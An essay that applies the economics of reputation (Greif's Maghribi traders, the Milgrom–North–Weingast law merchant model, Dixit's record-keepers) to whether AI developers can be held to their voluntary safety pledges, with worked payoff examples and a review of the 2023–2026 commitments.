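# Enforcing AI safety pledges through reputation: lessons from medieval merchants, credit bureaus and modern rating bodies

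## AI safety pledges and the idea of enforcing them by reputation

An AI safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its models. The largest developers have made many such pledges since 2023, some to governments and some in their own documents. Because many carry no legal penalty, much of the hope for these pledges rests on reputation. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation and lose the business, staff or access that depends on it.

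Traders and lenders faced a similar problem long before AI. An eleventh-century merchant who shipped goods to an agent across the Mediterranean, or a nineteenth-century wholesaler who gave credit to a distant shopkeeper, relied on promises that a court might be slow or unable to enforce. Some traders and lenders shared information about who had broken promises and refused to deal with the offenders. Historians and economists still disagree about how well this worked and how much it also depended on courts. Their debate bears directly on whether a similar system could make AI developers keep their pledges.

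### What the developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on each major model, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document described itself as "only a first step" towards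 binding obligations. Fortune (2023) noted that it did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the next round of pledges, which went further. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the text that the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

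In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, for example, is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When tests suggest that a model is nearing such a threshold, the company is supposed to tighten security around the model's weights and add safeguards against misuse. If those measures fall short, most frameworks call for a halt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve published frameworks it found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But outside reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a periodic report card on developers, have since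 judged that four leading companies weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Technology companies are still making new AI safety pledges. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December several of the same companies signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

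### What breaking a promise looks like

Under the sixth White House commitment, companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within the commitments' scope, including the safety evaluations they had run. A developer would clearly break this commitment if it released a model more powerful than anything on the market, sold access to it for a year, and never published a report. But if the report appeared six weeks after the launch, or appeared on time without the biological-weapons tests, the developer could dispute a critic's claim that it had broken its promise. The commitment sets no deadline, and it asks for results on dangerous capabilities only so far as it is responsible to disclose them.

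Some pledges are easier to check, such as the Seoul signatories' pledge to publish a framework by the French summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had failed to publish one. The Seoul text sets no penalty for failing to publish.

A company might sign a safety pledge and then fall short because signing is easy and brings goodwill the same day, while the burden of keeping the pledge comes later. Keeping it can mean spending staff time on tests, delaying a launch while a rival ships or, in the extreme case, earning nothing from a finished model. Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send and binds nobody, and a pledge with no penalty for breaking it can come close to that.

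Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, offer some evidence on how far companies kept their pledges. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public proof, up to the end of 2024, that each of the sixteen signatories had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Which promises companies kept is more telling than the average. All sixteen had reported what their models could do, which is useful marketing anyway. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which costs money and wins few customers.

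I would not lean on these numbers too heavily.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document, and companies have good reasons to keep their security practices private. A high score is also ambiguous, because a company might have done some of the same things without promising to. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

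### One deal, and then many

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two parties does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Suppose two merchants in distant ports, Adela and Bruno, agree to swap cloth. Good cloth costs the sender 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Worthless cloth costs the sender nothing. Each must ship before seeing what the other has sent. The first number in each cell is Adela's profit and the second is Bruno's.

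| | Bruno sends good cloth | Bruno sends rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Adela sends good cloth | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Adela sends rubbish | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bruno sends good cloth, Adela makes 3 by cheating and 2 by being honest. If he sends rubbish, she makes 0 by cheating and loses 1 by being honest. Cheating leaves her better off by 1 either way, and Bruno faces the same payoffs. Promising beforehand to be honest doesn't change those payoffs, so both send rubbish and earn nothing, when they could have earned 2 each by being honest.

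Two AI developers who have each promised to finish safety tests before release may be in a similar position. Each might prefer both of them testing to neither testing, yet gain the most by releasing early while the other finishes testing. This is an assumption about their payoffs, and a developer whose customers value careful testing would have different payoffs.

Now suppose Adela and Bruno trade every season without knowing which season will be the last. Each sends good cloth until the other cheats, and then never sends that person good cloth again. The discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round of dealings relative to this one. At *d* = 0.5, a profit of 2 next season is worth 1 today, and a profit of 2 the season after is worth 0.5.

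An honest trader earns 2 every season, which is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*) today. A trader who cheats earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays when 2/(1 − *d*) is at least 3, which means *d* is at least 1/3. If *d* is 0.5, honesty is worth 4 and cheating is worth 3. If *d* is 0.2, honesty is worth only 2.5, so the trader will sell bad cloth.

The discount factor *d* depends on patience, but it also falls when a party doubts that there will be a next round, because the firm may fail or the partner may leave. If cheating brings an extra gain of *g* over honesty, the threshold becomes *g*/(*g* + 2), so raising *g* from 1 to 10 raises the required *d* from 0.33 to 0.83. A developer who believes that the next model will permanently settle who leads the industry has a large *g* and a small *d*, the worst combination for keeping a promise. Even when *d* is high,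 repetition does not guarantee honesty, because if each merchant expects the other to send rubbish forever, sending rubbish is still the sensible reply.

### The third trader

Under bilateral reputation, only the victim punishes a cheat. This is a problem among AI developers, because a company that responds to a rival's skipped safety tests by skipping its own creates a second danger. Any useful penalty would have to come from others, perhaps customers, employees, investors or suppliers, most of whom have no broken contract of their own to complain about.

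Suppose a third merchant, Carlo, trades with Adela and Bruno in alternate seasons. If he cheats Adela and only she stops dealing with him, he gains 1 now and loses 2 every second season, starting two seasons from now. At *d* = 0.5 those losses are worth about 0.67 today, which is less than his gain, so he is better off cheating. If Bruno hears about it and also refuses to trade, Carlo loses 2 every season from the next one on. Those losses are worth 2 today, so he is better off not cheating. This is multilateral reputation, an arrangement in which people who were not cheated also refuse to deal with a cheat.

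The advantage grows with the size of the market. If Carlo has ten partners and meets each of them once every ten seasons, the threat of losing a single partner keeps him honest only if *d* is about 0.9 or more, whereas a *d* of 1/3 is still enough if all ten would drop him.

But Bruno has to find out what Carlo did, and he has to believe what he hears. If Carlo would have dealt honestly with him, each refusal to trade also costs Bruno a profit of 2, while everyone shares the benefit when cheats lose business. Bruno may therefore prefer to let others do the refusing. This free-riding on punishment can make the whole arrangement fail even when everybody knows exactly what Carlo did.

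### The jobs an institution must do

A few merchants in one port can do all this through gossip. Larger or more scattered groups need an institution, which must do seven jobs whatever form it takes.

1. Define a breach. Adela and Bruno must agree on what counts as rubbish. For AI pledges this means settling, for instance, how late a safety report can be before it is a broken promise.
2. Detect it. Bad cloth shows itself when the bale is opened, whereas a safety test that a developer never ran may leave no trace outside the building.
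3. Judge it. Somebody has to hear both sides and decide, since Carlo will say that the cloth got wet at sea.
4. Record the result, so that it outlasts the memories of the people involved.
5. Tell others, in time for them to use the information before their next deal.
6. Get them to act on it, although acting costs them something.
7. Correct mistakes. A false accusation can ruin an honest trader, and a record full of false accusations soon deters nobody.

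Doing some of these jobs well does not make up for leaving out the others. The September 2026 accord is an example. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each of the six companies is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have a committee of independent board members meet by then to review compliance. These steps help somewhat with detection and leave judging partly to the company's own board. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The sixth job is the least developed, since Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signing came with no announced enforcement mechanism.

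### Three views of whether it can work

According to the private-enforcement view, a well-designed private institution can do these jobs well enough to make promises binding without a state. Its best-known defenders are the economic historian Avner Greif, who studied eleventh-century Mediterranean traders, and Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who modelled the private judges of medieval fairs.

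According to the public-enforcement view, such institutions worked only because public courts and rulers backed them. Sheilagh Ogilvie and Jeremy Edwards have argued for this view by re-examining the same medieval evidence and finding that courts and rulers were involved.

According to the mixed view, pooled information handles routine enforcement, while law keeps that information accurate and backs the penalties. The view has no single main advocate, but a model by the economists Scott Masten and Jens Prüfer comes close to it. In their model, traders' communities and courts support honest dealing in different kinds of transaction.

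## How the Maghribi traders punished cheating agents together

Avner Greif based his case for private enforcement on a group of Jewish traders who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They had migrated from Iraq to Tunisia and became known as Maghribis, after the Maghrib, the western part of the Muslim world. They shipped goods such as pepper between Tunisia, Sicily and Egypt. Most of what historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The congregation kept any papers that might contain the name of God, including business letters. Greif (2012) counts 818 published documents about known traders in *The Maghribi traders*, most of them letters between merchants and agents.

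A merchant who sailed with his own goods risked the voyage and could be in only one port at a time. An agent abroad could unload the cargo, pay the customs and bribes, and decide when and to whom to sell. The merchant saw almost none of this, so the agent could pocket some of the money and blame thieves or a bad market. Greif's first article on the traders, *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), mentions an agent who in 1095 received 70 dinars and reported losing all but 20. The merchant was certain the agent had cheated him but could not sue. The missing 50 dinars would have supported a middle-class family for about 18 months to two years.

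### The wage that keeps an agent honest

A merchant who expects theft will not hire an agent, so honest agents lose work too. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) uses a simple model to explain how the Maghribis avoided this problem. The formula below follows a restatement of the model in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord, 2006), simplified by assuming that an agent without work earns nothing.

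Each season a merchant offers his agent a wage, *W*. The agent can sell the goods honestly and take the wage, or he can embezzle an amount *A*, after which the merchant fires him. Even an honest agent may lose his job through war or bankruptcy, with probability *s*. An unemployed honest agent has a chance *h* of finding a new merchant in any season. As before, *d* is the discount factor.

Let *V* be what an honest agent's job is worth to him today. He earns *W* now. Next season he either still has the job or is looking for another, and looking for a job is worth only a fraction *H* of having one, because he may have to wait. That fraction is *H* = *h*/(1 − *d*(1 − *h*)). So

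*V* = *W* + *d*(1 − *s*)*V* + *dsHV*

If he cheats, he gets *A* once and, provided every merchant refuses him afterwards, nothing more. Honesty pays when *V* is at least *A*, which means

*W* ≥ *A* × [1 − *d*(1 − *s*) − *dsH*]

Suppose the agent could steal 100 dinars, *d* is 0.9, *s* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.5. Then *H* is about 0.91, and a wage of 11.6 dinars keeps him honest.

An agent whom everybody knows to be a cheat has an *h* of zero, so his *H* is also zero, and the lowest wage that keeps him honest is 28 dinars. An honest agent who steals loses both his present job and his prospects of another one. The known cheat has already lost those prospects, so only a higher wage will stop him stealing again.

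This gives each merchant a selfish reason to join the boycott. Suppose a venture brings in 120 dinars before the agent's wage, and the merchant could make 100 without an agent. Hiring an honest agent at 11.6 dinars leaves him 8.4 better off than trading alone, while hiring the cheat at 28 leaves him 8 worse off. If he offers the cheat only 11.6, the cheat will rob him. A Maghribi merchant in Greif's model therefore makes money by refusing to hire a cheat, unlike Bruno in the earlier example, who lost money by refusing to trade with Carlo and was tempted to leave the punishing to others.

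All the agents in the model are equally willing to steal. A known cheat needs higher pay to stay honest only because each merchant expects the others not to hire him. If merchants expected each other to ignore past cheating, a fired cheat would find work as easily as anyone else. With the same numbers, every agent would then need 64 dinars to stay honest, which is more than any merchant would pay. In *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, a chapter of his 2006 book, Greif argues that merchants in twelfth-century Genoa did expect each other to ignore past cheating, and he thinks they relied more on courts as a result.

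The argument also depends on jobs sometimes ending even when the agent hasn't cheated. If *s* is zero, both wages are 10 dinars, because an agent who will never need another merchant doesn't care what other merchants think of him.

### Two accusations in the letters

Word spread that Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another Maghribi's money. Abun complained in a letter to Hayyim, a former associate from Palermo, that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that nobody would go into partnership with him. He eventually cleared his name, but according to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, he had little success in keeping up or extending his network.

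The other case dates from around 1040. Ya'qub ibn 'Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yahya ben Musa of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After appealing to a court several times without result, Ya'qub threatened to denounce Yahya to Jewish communities "in east and west". Yahya wrote that people turned hostile and that those who owed him money conspired to withhold it. His name later appears on a list of people receiving communal charity. Ya'qub had a reputation too, and the leader of the Jews in North Africa comforted Yahya by remarking that Ya'qub had done this sort of thing before.

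In both cases, people who had no part in the quarrel acted on it, which fits the model. But we can't tell from these cases how often that happened. Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's cases proves that a coalition existed. Greif rejects their reading.

### What the arrangement needed

The Maghribi traders had to limit membership in their group because an outsider who served one of them could not expect the others to hire him later. He had less to lose by cheating, so he would have needed a higher wage to stay honest. In a sample of the letters, Greif found that only 2% of agents were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims did plenty of other business together.

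The traders also needed to hear how agents had behaved. About 15% of the content of their letters concerned other traders' behaviour, more than any other subject except the transactions themselves. They had good reason to seek this news, since a merchant who knew nothing of an agent's past might offer a cheat the ordinary wage and lose his cargo. Agents helped by doing important business in front of witnesses and naming the witnesses in their reports.

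Traders also broadly agreed on how an agent should behave, which helped them punish cheating together. Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo sold an associate's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the associate, though the law did not require it and he was planning to cut back their dealings. Greif argues that Khalluf was protecting his reputation among the other traders.

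Most Maghribi traders were both merchants and agents, which made the penalty for cheating heavier. When a trader who had cheated as an agent later sent out his own goods, his agents could rob him without anyone punishing them. *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* therefore treats a merchant's capital as a bond that he forfeits by cheating. Among traders who appear repeatedly in the records, 71% of the Maghribis played both roles, compared with 21% of traders in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

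### Letting a cheat buy his way back

Harbord accepts much of this account but asks why the victim would start the boycott. If an agent robs a merchant and nobody else knows, the merchant does best to keep him and say nothing. Finding a replacement takes time and money, and the replacement will be no more honest than the old agent, who will behave from now on if he gets the usual wage. Agents can foresee this, so the threat of a boycott doesn't stop them from cheating. Greif's model avoids the problem only if replacing an agent takes no time or money, or if every merchant can see every theft. Harbord finds neither assumption believable, since the traders sometimes kept their affairs secret. One of them wrote that nobody but himself knew who owned the consignment he was handling.

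Harbord's solution comes from the traders' own practice. They shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim, which gave the victim a reason to speak up. In one letter, a trader explained that he had released his agent from a debt for 100 dinars and asked his correspondent to "please take note of this". In the example above, an agent who had stolen 100 dinars would be willing to repay up to 88.4 to stay in business. Repaying that much would leave him with 11.6, the wage he would have earned honestly, so he would gain nothing from the theft even though the victim wasn't fully repaid.

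But merchants can now profit from false accusations. The Maghribis responded by letting traders cheat a merchant who had himself cheated, and Harbord assumes that false accusers faced the same penalty for one season. With the same numbers as before, false accusations become unprofitable once the chance of exposure reaches about 48%, which would be hard to achieve with witnesses in distant ports.

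Compensation is most useful when nobody can be sure who is guilty. Ships sank and pirates took cargoes, and an agent could not always prove it. If merchants forgave every unproven loss, agents would invent shipwrecks, but permanently banning every agent who reported one would exclude honest men too. Suppose 5% of working agents suffer such a loss each season and no newcomers replace them. After fourteen seasons about half of them would be gone, and before long there would be too few agents in good standing for merchants to go on refusing the rest. Agents who can pay compensation instead stay in the trade. An unlucky agent still pays for a loss he didn't cause, but one payment harms him less than losing his living would. Harbord simply assumes that he can afford it.

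*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) also favours forgiveness. It shows that under permanent ostracism, a victim may prefer to start cheating too rather than report truthfully that he was cheated. This temptation is so strong that the community achieves no more cooperation than each pair of partners could alone. Letting guilty members return can increase cooperation.

It is harder to say how readily the Maghribis forgave in practice. Harbord's main example of reinstatement is an embezzler in Jerusalem who, according to Greif (1993), resumed trading after compensating his victim. The embezzler appears to be Abun, who had so much trouble finding partners afterwards. Harbord found no evidence that the traders used fixed-length bans, so he did not model them.

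### How far AI developers resemble the traders

The leading AI developers are few and know each other well. By that measure they are a tighter group than the Maghribis, whose two main traders alone had more than 550 associates between them. But customers would have to do much of the shunning, and most of them don't know each other.

AI developers are also harder to shun because there are so few of them. Greif assumes there are more agents than merchants, so a merchant who fires a cheating agent can find an honest replacement. But a business that needs a leading model has only a handful of suppliers. If it avoided the four developers that the AI Safety Index's reviewers faulted over their promises to pause, it would have few others to choose from.

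Broken AI safety pledges are harder to detect than cheating was among the Maghribis. A merchant could ask a friend in Palermo what pepper had been selling for, but a customer has no similar way to check whether a developer ran its safety tests. Customers also lack anything like the Maghribis' shared understanding of what counts as a breach. Once a breach is discovered, news of it can reach customers within hours, whereas a Maghribi letter had to wait for a ship.

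Developers and customers rarely swap roles, so a developer that breaks a pledge does not have to entrust its own goods to the people it let down. But some signatories depend on one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power that other developers need, and the threat of losing access to it is closer to the one Maghribi agents faced.

A developer can make amends for some breaches by publishing an overdue report or running a missed test late. Customers could treat this in much the same way as the Maghribis treated a repaid debt. The developer has no comparable remedy once a thief has copied a model's weights.

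The biggest difference between the traders and a developer's customers is who gets hurt by the cheating. A merchant who hired a known cheat put his own cargo at risk, which is why the cheat cost him 28 dinars instead of 11.6. A company that buys from a developer that skipped its biological-weapons tests gets the same model at the same price, perhaps sooner, and if disaster follows, most of the victims will be strangers. Under Greif's model, that customer has no selfish reason to go elsewhere, so the temptation to leave the punishing to others returns. Promises about security are a partial exception, because a hospital that sends patient records to a model needs the developer to protect its systems and would have reason to avoid one that had lied about doing so.

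## The law merchant model and its central record-keeper

The Maghribis belonged to one community and wrote to each other about cheats. At the Champagne fairs in north-eastern France, merchants from distant regions often dealt with people they knew nothing about. Sellers brought samples and promised to deliver the rest later, and a seller who then sent poor cloth might never come back. Yet from the late twelfth century to the middle of the thirteenth, these fairs were the centre of western Europe's international trade.

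*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a private judge could have kept medieval merchants honest without the power to jail them or seize their goods. The judge hears complaints, keeps a list of people who have refused to pay damages, and tells traders who is on it. A record-keeper is a person or body that does all this. One inspiration for the model was the notaries who registered contracts in Italian cities. Merchants used them widely, although a notary could not force anyone to keep a promise.

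The term "law merchant" also refers to a commercial code that merchants supposedly shared across Europe. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some research casts doubt on whether that code existed. The judge in the model could work with any rules that both traders understood.

### Cheating among strangers

The basic deal is a prisoner's dilemma like Adela and Bruno's. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. Neither earns anything if both cheat or if they refuse to trade.

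If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, two traders can be honest with each other even if they never meet again (Theorem 1). A cheat's next partner punishes him by cheating him, even though he cheated somebody else. He accepts one season of this because it restores his good name. He gained α − 1 by cheating and loses 1 + β the season after, so cheating doesn't pay if the discount factor, *d*, is at least (α − 1)/(1 + β). He must also prefer taking his punishment now to cheating again and taking it later, which requires *d* to be at least β/(1 + β). In Adela and Bruno's cloth trade, α is 1.5 and β is 0.5, with the profit from honest trade set at 1, so both thresholds are 1/3.

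In Theorem 2, Milgrom and colleagues remove traders' information about each other's past conduct by imagining two endless lines of traders moving past each other. No pair meets twice, and no news of a trader's conduct reaches his later partners. Since nothing a trader does today can affect his future, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

That result depends on the lines being endless. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that people in a group of fixed size can sometimes keep cooperating even when each knows only his own experience. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everybody, so distrust spreads, and fear of setting this off keeps people honest. But a single lapse ends honest dealing permanently. *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2011) tested the idea in a laboratory with volunteers who changed partners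 anonymously every round. Although the threat of contagion could in theory have kept all of them honest, they trusted each other, and repaid trust, only about a third of the time.

Wolitzky (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *Cooperation in Large Societies*. In a model where a few people behave badly whatever the consequences, a large group has to identify individual cheats, which takes a lot of information.

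### The six steps

The judge supplies this information, but traders have to pay for it and then act on it. Each season has six steps.

1. Before a deal, each trader may pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, and each chooses whether to cheat.
3. A trader who paid for a query may complain to the judge, at a cost of *C*.
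4. If the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages, *J*.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him *f*(*J*), which is at least *J* and can be much more. A merchant whose wealth is mostly in land, for example, may have to sell some of it at a loss.
6. If he refuses, the judge permanently records the unpaid judgment.

Milgrom and colleagues ask when it is in everyone's interest to use this system as intended. Under the intended behavior, traders with clean records always buy the query. They deal honestly if both parties have bought it and neither has an unpaid judgment, and otherwise they cheat or refuse to trade. Victims complain, and a cheat pays the damages unless he already has an unpaid judgment.

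Unlike in the earlier example, Bruno now loses nothing by turning Carlo away. If Carlo has an unpaid judgment, he has no good name left to protect and expects Bruno to cheat him anyway, so he will cheat Bruno.

Bruno needs only a yes or no from the judge for this, not Carlo's trading history, and Almendares regards this as the paper's key result. A longer record of a different kind could be less useful. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) shows that traders may all end up cheating, however many of a partner's past actions they can see, when the extra gain from cheating is larger against an honest partner than against another cheat. The judge's verdict distinguishes a trader who robbed an honest partner from one who refused to deal with a known cheat, which a bare list of actions doesn't do.

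### What a clean record must be worth

According to Theorem 3, everyone has reason to use the system as intended exactly when

(1 − *Q*)*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)]

The left side is the value of a clean record. A trader in good standing earns 1 − *Q* every season, starting with the next one, while a trader who has refused to pay a judgment earns nothing. A cheat will refuse to pay if paying would cost him more than his clean record is worth.

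The right side is the least that paying damages can cost him. It must be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or he could cheat, pay the damages and still profit. It must also be at least *f*(*C*), so that the award covers the victim's cost of complaining. Otherwise victims would not complain, and the judge would never hear about the cheating.

In the most demanding of Milgrom and colleagues' three numerical examples, a trader earns seven times as much by cheating as by dealing honestly. A query costs 0.33, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever a cheat hands over is lost before it reaches the victim. With *d* at 0.9, a clean record is worth 0.67 × 0.9/0.1, or about 6.03. Cheating brings an extra 6, and a cheat must also hand over 6 for the victim to receive 3, so the condition barely holds. If *d* falls to 0.8, a clean record is worth only 2.68. A cheat would then rather leave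 the fairs for good than hand over 6, and victims who foresee this won't complain.

The published table lists the judgment in this example as 6. That figure fits the condition only if it is *f*(*J*), the cost to the cheat, so the award *J* must be 3. If the victim had to receive 6, the cheat would have to give up 12, and he would refuse.

Under the model's assumptions, the victim lost more than 5 in the original deal, and the 3 he receives only covers the cost of complaining, as do the awards in the other two examples. The judge can't award much more than 3, because then the cheat wouldn't pay. If *d* were 0.95 instead of 0.9, a cheat would give up as much as 12.7 to stay in business. The judge could then award about 6.4, and the victim would recover some of his loss.

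These examples only narrowly satisfy the condition. In the most demanding one, raising the price of a query from 0.33 to 0.34 would violate it. Any case with lower costs, less temptation or more frequent trade also satisfies the condition, and Milgrom and colleagues think it holds for a wide range of plausible values.

When the condition holds, nobody cheats, so nobody pays *C* or *J*. The only running cost is *Q*, which in this example takes a third of every honest trader's profit. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that state courts later replaced private judges partly because the courts' power to use force could save traders this expense.

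### How traders come to pay for the record

Checking a partner's record costs a trader *Q*, but much of the benefit goes to other people, because cheats do less business when traders check. His later partners would not know if he had skipped the check. A self-interested trader would therefore leave the checking to others.

Milgrom and colleagues solve this by allowing only traders who have paid for a query to complain to the judge. A trader who skips the query has no protection in that deal, and his partner can see this and will cheat him. In the example above, skipping it would save him 0.33 but leave him earning nothing, while paying would earn him 0.67. The fees traders pay to protect themselves also support a record that protects everyone, and they give the judge an income in seasons when nobody complains.

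In *On Modes of Economic Governance*, Dixit (2001) models a record-keeper who sells this kind of information for profit. His real-life example is Peppe, a go-between in Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia. A cattle-breeder and a butcher each paid Peppe a percentage of the deal because each knew the other wanted to cheat him. Peppe charged 2% for information and more when he guaranteed the deal.

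The record-keeper in Dixit's model records only thefts from his own customers. If he also recorded thefts from everyone else, traders would be safe without paying him and would stop paying. He therefore has a financial reason to leave non-customers unprotected. An AI safety tracker that publishes its scores to everyone can't earn money this way and needs another source of funding.

A record may deter cheating even if few people pay to see it. In one version of their experiment, Duffy and colleagues charged a small fee to see a partner's past behaviour. Only about a quarter of the volunteers deciding whether to trust someone paid it. Yet trust and repayment were significantly higher than when no records existed, perhaps because the people on record couldn't tell who had looked. In the 1990 model, by contrast, everyone pays. The researchers didn't depend on the fees to keep their records, but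 a judge who lived on his fees would have to charge the few remaining buyers more.

### Getting victims to complain

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* found that victims may keep quiet if traders shun cheats permanently, even when complaining is free. Ali and Miller (2020) explain why in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*. Suppose Bruno and his partners can all cheat one another. Adela trusts Bruno partly because he has other valuable partners to lose. If he tells her that one of them has cheated him, she learns that he now has less to lose, and she trusts him less. So he hides it, even if he has proof.

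The problem disappears if only one side can cheat. For example, when buyers pay first, a seller can withhold the goods from anyone who pays too little. Buyers then have no temptation to cheat, so sellers don't need to worry about how much a buyer has to lose, and buyers can report dishonest sellers freely. AI safety pledges are closer to this case, since the developer has made a promise and its customers usually haven't.

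Fear of retaliation can also keep victims quiet. Wolitzky describes evidence from eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often rated a buyer soon after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay changed its rules so that only buyers could give ratings. The judge in the 1990 model gives victims some protection because he awards damages only after checking who cheated. Victims also have a reason to speak because they can win damages, which they can't get through gossip.

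Some people will complain without being paid to. In a laboratory experiment by Kamei and Putterman (2015), participants could spend money to report a partner who had cheated them, though they gained nothing by it. Most of those who had cooperated reported the cheat when doing so could reduce his future profits and help his next partner. The cost of complaining may therefore deter fewer victims than the model predicts.

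### A judge who takes bribes

In Theorem 3 the judge is honest and never wrong. Milgrom and colleagues then consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to falsely report an unpaid judgment against him if he refuses. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the trader can't warn anyone else.

The trader's defence is to expect that if he pays once, the judge will come back every season and take all his profit. A trader who pays the bribe therefore has no future earnings to protect. He may as well cheat his partner that same season, collect α and ignore the judgment. If he refuses the bribe, he misses one season's trade and then carries on as before. By Theorem 4, refusing is the better choice, however small the bribe, if

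α ≤ *Q* + *d*(1 − *Q*)/(1 − *d*)

The judge then makes no threats, because he would gain nothing from them and would lose the fee from each trader who refuses. But none of the three examples meets this condition at its original discount factor.

| Cost of a query, *Q* | Gain from cheating, α | Original *d* | Largest α that Theorem 4 allows | *d* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
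| 0.50 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 7 | 0.90 | 6.36 | 0.91 |

A clean record has to be worth at least α − 1 to keep traders honest, and at least α − *Q* to make them refuse to pay bribes. The difference is the season's profit a trader gives up by refusing. In the third example the shortfall is small, but at a *d* of 0.90 a trader would still pay any bribe below about 0.64 and then rob his partner. This doesn't prove that a corrupt judge would ruin the trade, since traders might find another way to deter him.

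Dixit finds that extortion is fairly easy to deter if each victim stops being a customer. A record-keeper who demands a second fee gains one fee now and loses that customer's fees from the next round on. If serving customers costs little, this loss is enough to deter him as long as his effective discount factor is above about 1/2. This factor includes the chance that both he and the customer will still be there next round. A record-keeper who expects a rival to replace him soon therefore has less reason to avoid extortion, and Dixit adds that rivals will fight hardest over the most profitable markets.

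Bribes from guilty traders are harder to stop than extortion of honest ones. A trader with an unpaid judgment can bribe the judge to hide it, then cheat an honest partner and ignore the new judgment as well. In the third example, this earns him 6.67 after the query fee, which he can share with the judge. An honest trader who faces extortion knows about it and can take his business elsewhere, but a bribe benefits both the judge and the guilty trader, and the next victim doesn't know about it. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of dishonesty to prevent, and they left the problem unsolved.

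Dixit looks at a similar bribe and explains why even the victim may not realise what happened. Some people in his model cheat whatever the consequences, and they have no past for anyone to record. A customer who loses money can't tell whether the record-keeper betrayed him or he happened to meet one of these people. Dixit's solution is for the customer to leave the record-keeper with some fixed probability after every such loss. This can keep the record-keeper honest, but some customers will also leave an honest one.

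The record-keeper's fee must also be high enough to make customers worth keeping and low enough that they would rather stay honest than cheat and lose the service, though in some markets no fee meets both conditions.

### One fair and one name

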